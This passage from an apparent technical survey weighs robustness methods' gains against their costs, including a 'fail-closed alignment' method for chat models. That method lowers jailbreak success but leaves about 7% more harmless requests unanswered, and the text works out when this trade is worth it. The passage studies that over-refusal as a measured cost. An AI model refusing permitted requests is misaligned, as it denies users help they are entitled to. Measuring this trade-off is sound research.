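Adding masking as an extra task roughly doubles the computation per step and helps about as much as having 30% more text. The extra computation is reasonable only when more text isn't available. The ten rounds of fail-closed alignment add very little computation compared with pretraining.

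Extra computation that recurs with every decision, such as processing the many masked copies in randomized ablation, matters more for a widely used model. But concentrating a model's computation, as in weight-sparse language models, can require far more compute than most ways of spreading evidence.

### Comparing the methods

The table sets the main gain from each method beside its main cost. Arrows run from the ordinary model to the modified one.

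| Method and test | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature partition aggregation, small photos | Half the photos provably withstand any 13 altered pixels | Accuracy of 62.4%, compared with well over 90% for normal networks |
| Soft Medoid, citation network | Added links provably withstood: 0.25 → 0.89 on average | Accuracy: 82.3% → 77.0% |
| Capped weights, Android malware | Altered features needed to cut detection to 60%: 2 → 15 | Detection without an attack: 90% → 69% in a later test |
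| Input dropout, small photos | Accuracy on corrupted photos: 75.1% → 80.4% | Accuracy on standard photos: 95.2% → 94.2% |
| Spectral decoupling, hair colour | Accuracy on the worst group: 40.4% → 83.2% | Overall accuracy: 94.6% → 91.6% |
| Fail-closed alignment, chat models | Successful jailbreaks: 28.4% → 1.6% | Harmless requests answered: 95.4% → 88.5% |
| Random token replacement, scarce text | Lowest loss: 4.015 → 3.841 | Passes needed: 16 → 28 |
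| Dropout on internal features, repeated text | Average benchmark score: 46.83 → 51.30 | Lower ability when the model sees each text only once |

Ranking the methods by these numbers would be unfair. Feature partition aggregation appears to reduce accuracy far more than input dropout does, but it guarantees a result against the worst possible choice of pixels. Input dropout only improved average accuracy on noise and blur that were not designed to fool the network. The two language-model rows at the bottom involve no attacker.

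Two rows also combine results from different experiments. The gain from capped weights comes from a simulation on older apps, and the loss comes from newer apps at detection thresholds that the researchers hadn't matched. For dropout on internal features, the gain and the drawback come from different models trained on different data.

Comparisons within one test are much safer than comparisons across tests. Replacing 15% of tokens beat masking 15% of them, with the model, text and number of passes held the same. Fail-closed alignment can also be fairly compared with latent adversarial training, because Coalson and Hong tested both on the same chat models and attacks.

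Where a row gives both the gain and the loss as accuracy on the same task, we can compare them using the break-even formula. Input dropout gives a net gain in accuracy if more than about 16% of the photos are corrupted. Spectral decoupling does so if photos from the worst group replace more than about 7% of the ordinary ones.

Whether fail-closed alignment is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to give a harmful answer than to refuse a harmless request. If the two are equally bad, it is worthwhile only when jailbreak attempts make up more than about 20% of requests. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 2.5%.
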